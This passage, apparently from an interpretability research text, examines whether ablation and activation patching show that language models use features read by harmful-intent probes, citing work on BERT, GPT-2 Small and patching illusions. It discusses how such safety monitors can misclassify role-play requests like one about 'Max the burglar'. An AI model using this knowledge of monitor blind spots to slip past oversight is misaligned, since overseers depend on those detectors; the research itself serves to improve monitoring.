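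The evidence thus favours causal features in several settings but not as a general rule. A safety monitor also needs to detect whether a request is harmful, whereas a causal feature for harmful intent would show whether the model treats it as harmful. If the model misclassifies the request to Max the burglar, a detector that reads this feature will probably misclassify it too. A monitor might do better with information that the model fails to use, such as the correct answers that probes found in some models on trials those models failed.

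### When an intervention has a misleading effect

Removing directions can damage more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the removed property back as an explicit label and retraining the final layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for syntactic relations, so removing the syntactic relations had probably destroyed other information too. In one of Jiang's models, removing 100 random directions out of 128 eliminated 59% of the accuracy above chance on a task about nested brackets. A large drop is therefore meaningful only when compared with the drop from removing the same number of random directions.

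Comparing the probe's direction with random directions doesn't rule out an effect from a correlated property. If harmful requests in the training data are usually commands, the probe's direction may also encode whether a prompt is a command. Removing that direction could make the model refuse less because it no longer represents the prompt as a command, and removing random directions would not reproduce that effect.

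Patching can also make a model use a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explain how. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first distinguishes two kinds of prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second is always zero on these prompts, but would change the output if it were not. The activations are g = (1, 0) and h = (−1, 0). Patching from g into h along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

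h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes as if v encoded the difference between the prompts. In the unmodified model, only the first number varies, and it has no effect on the output. Removing v instead of patching it would cause the same problem, because it also changes the second number, turning (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5).

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Patching along this direction, which lies inside one MLP, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they first removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference.

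They also patched a direction in the residual stream, which reversed the model's preference in 74.8% of cases. Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore changed the effect little. They consider the residual stream safer for such tests because all information from earlier layers has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass any single MLP. Huang and colleagues took their features from the residual stream, so this illusion is less likely in their results.

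### Repeating the removal on shifted data

Most removal experiments use only one kind of data, so they don't show whether a model uses a feature in the same way after a shift. Suppose a frozen probe for harmful intent works on plain requests but fails on role-play, while a retrained probe works on role-play. Researchers could ask the model whether each request is harmful and measure how much removing each probe's direction changes its answers:

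| Frozen probe's direction, plain requests | Frozen probe's direction, role-play | Retrained probe's direction, role-play | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no effect | no effect | effect | the frozen probe learned a correlate |
| effect | no effect | effect | the model's encoding changed |
| effect | no effect | no effect | the model doesn't use the concept in role-play |
| effect | effect | effect | the model uses the frozen probe's direction in both, and something else disturbs the probe's score |

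Removing the direction that a detector reads could show whether the detector learned a correlate of the concept or the model encodes the concept differently out of distribution. Probe scores often can't separate these two cases. If the removal had no effect on the model's behaviour, this would be evidence that the model doesn't use the information only if a newly trained probe also failed to find it. Otherwise, the model might be relying on another copy. If there were an effect, it would have to be clearly larger than the effect of removing random directions.

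The category results in *Decodability is Not Causality* come close to such a comparison, but the researchers chose the latents using both affirmative and negated statements, so neither kind was new to the method. Removing 16 shared latents flipped 44 of 420 answers to affirmative statements (10.5%) and 24 of 420 answers to negated ones (5.7%). The model may rely less on these latents when a statement contains "not", or it may have been more certain of its answers to negated statements, so that removing the latents flipped fewer of them. Measuring the change in the model's preference for "True" over "False", instead of counting flips, would show which explanation is right.
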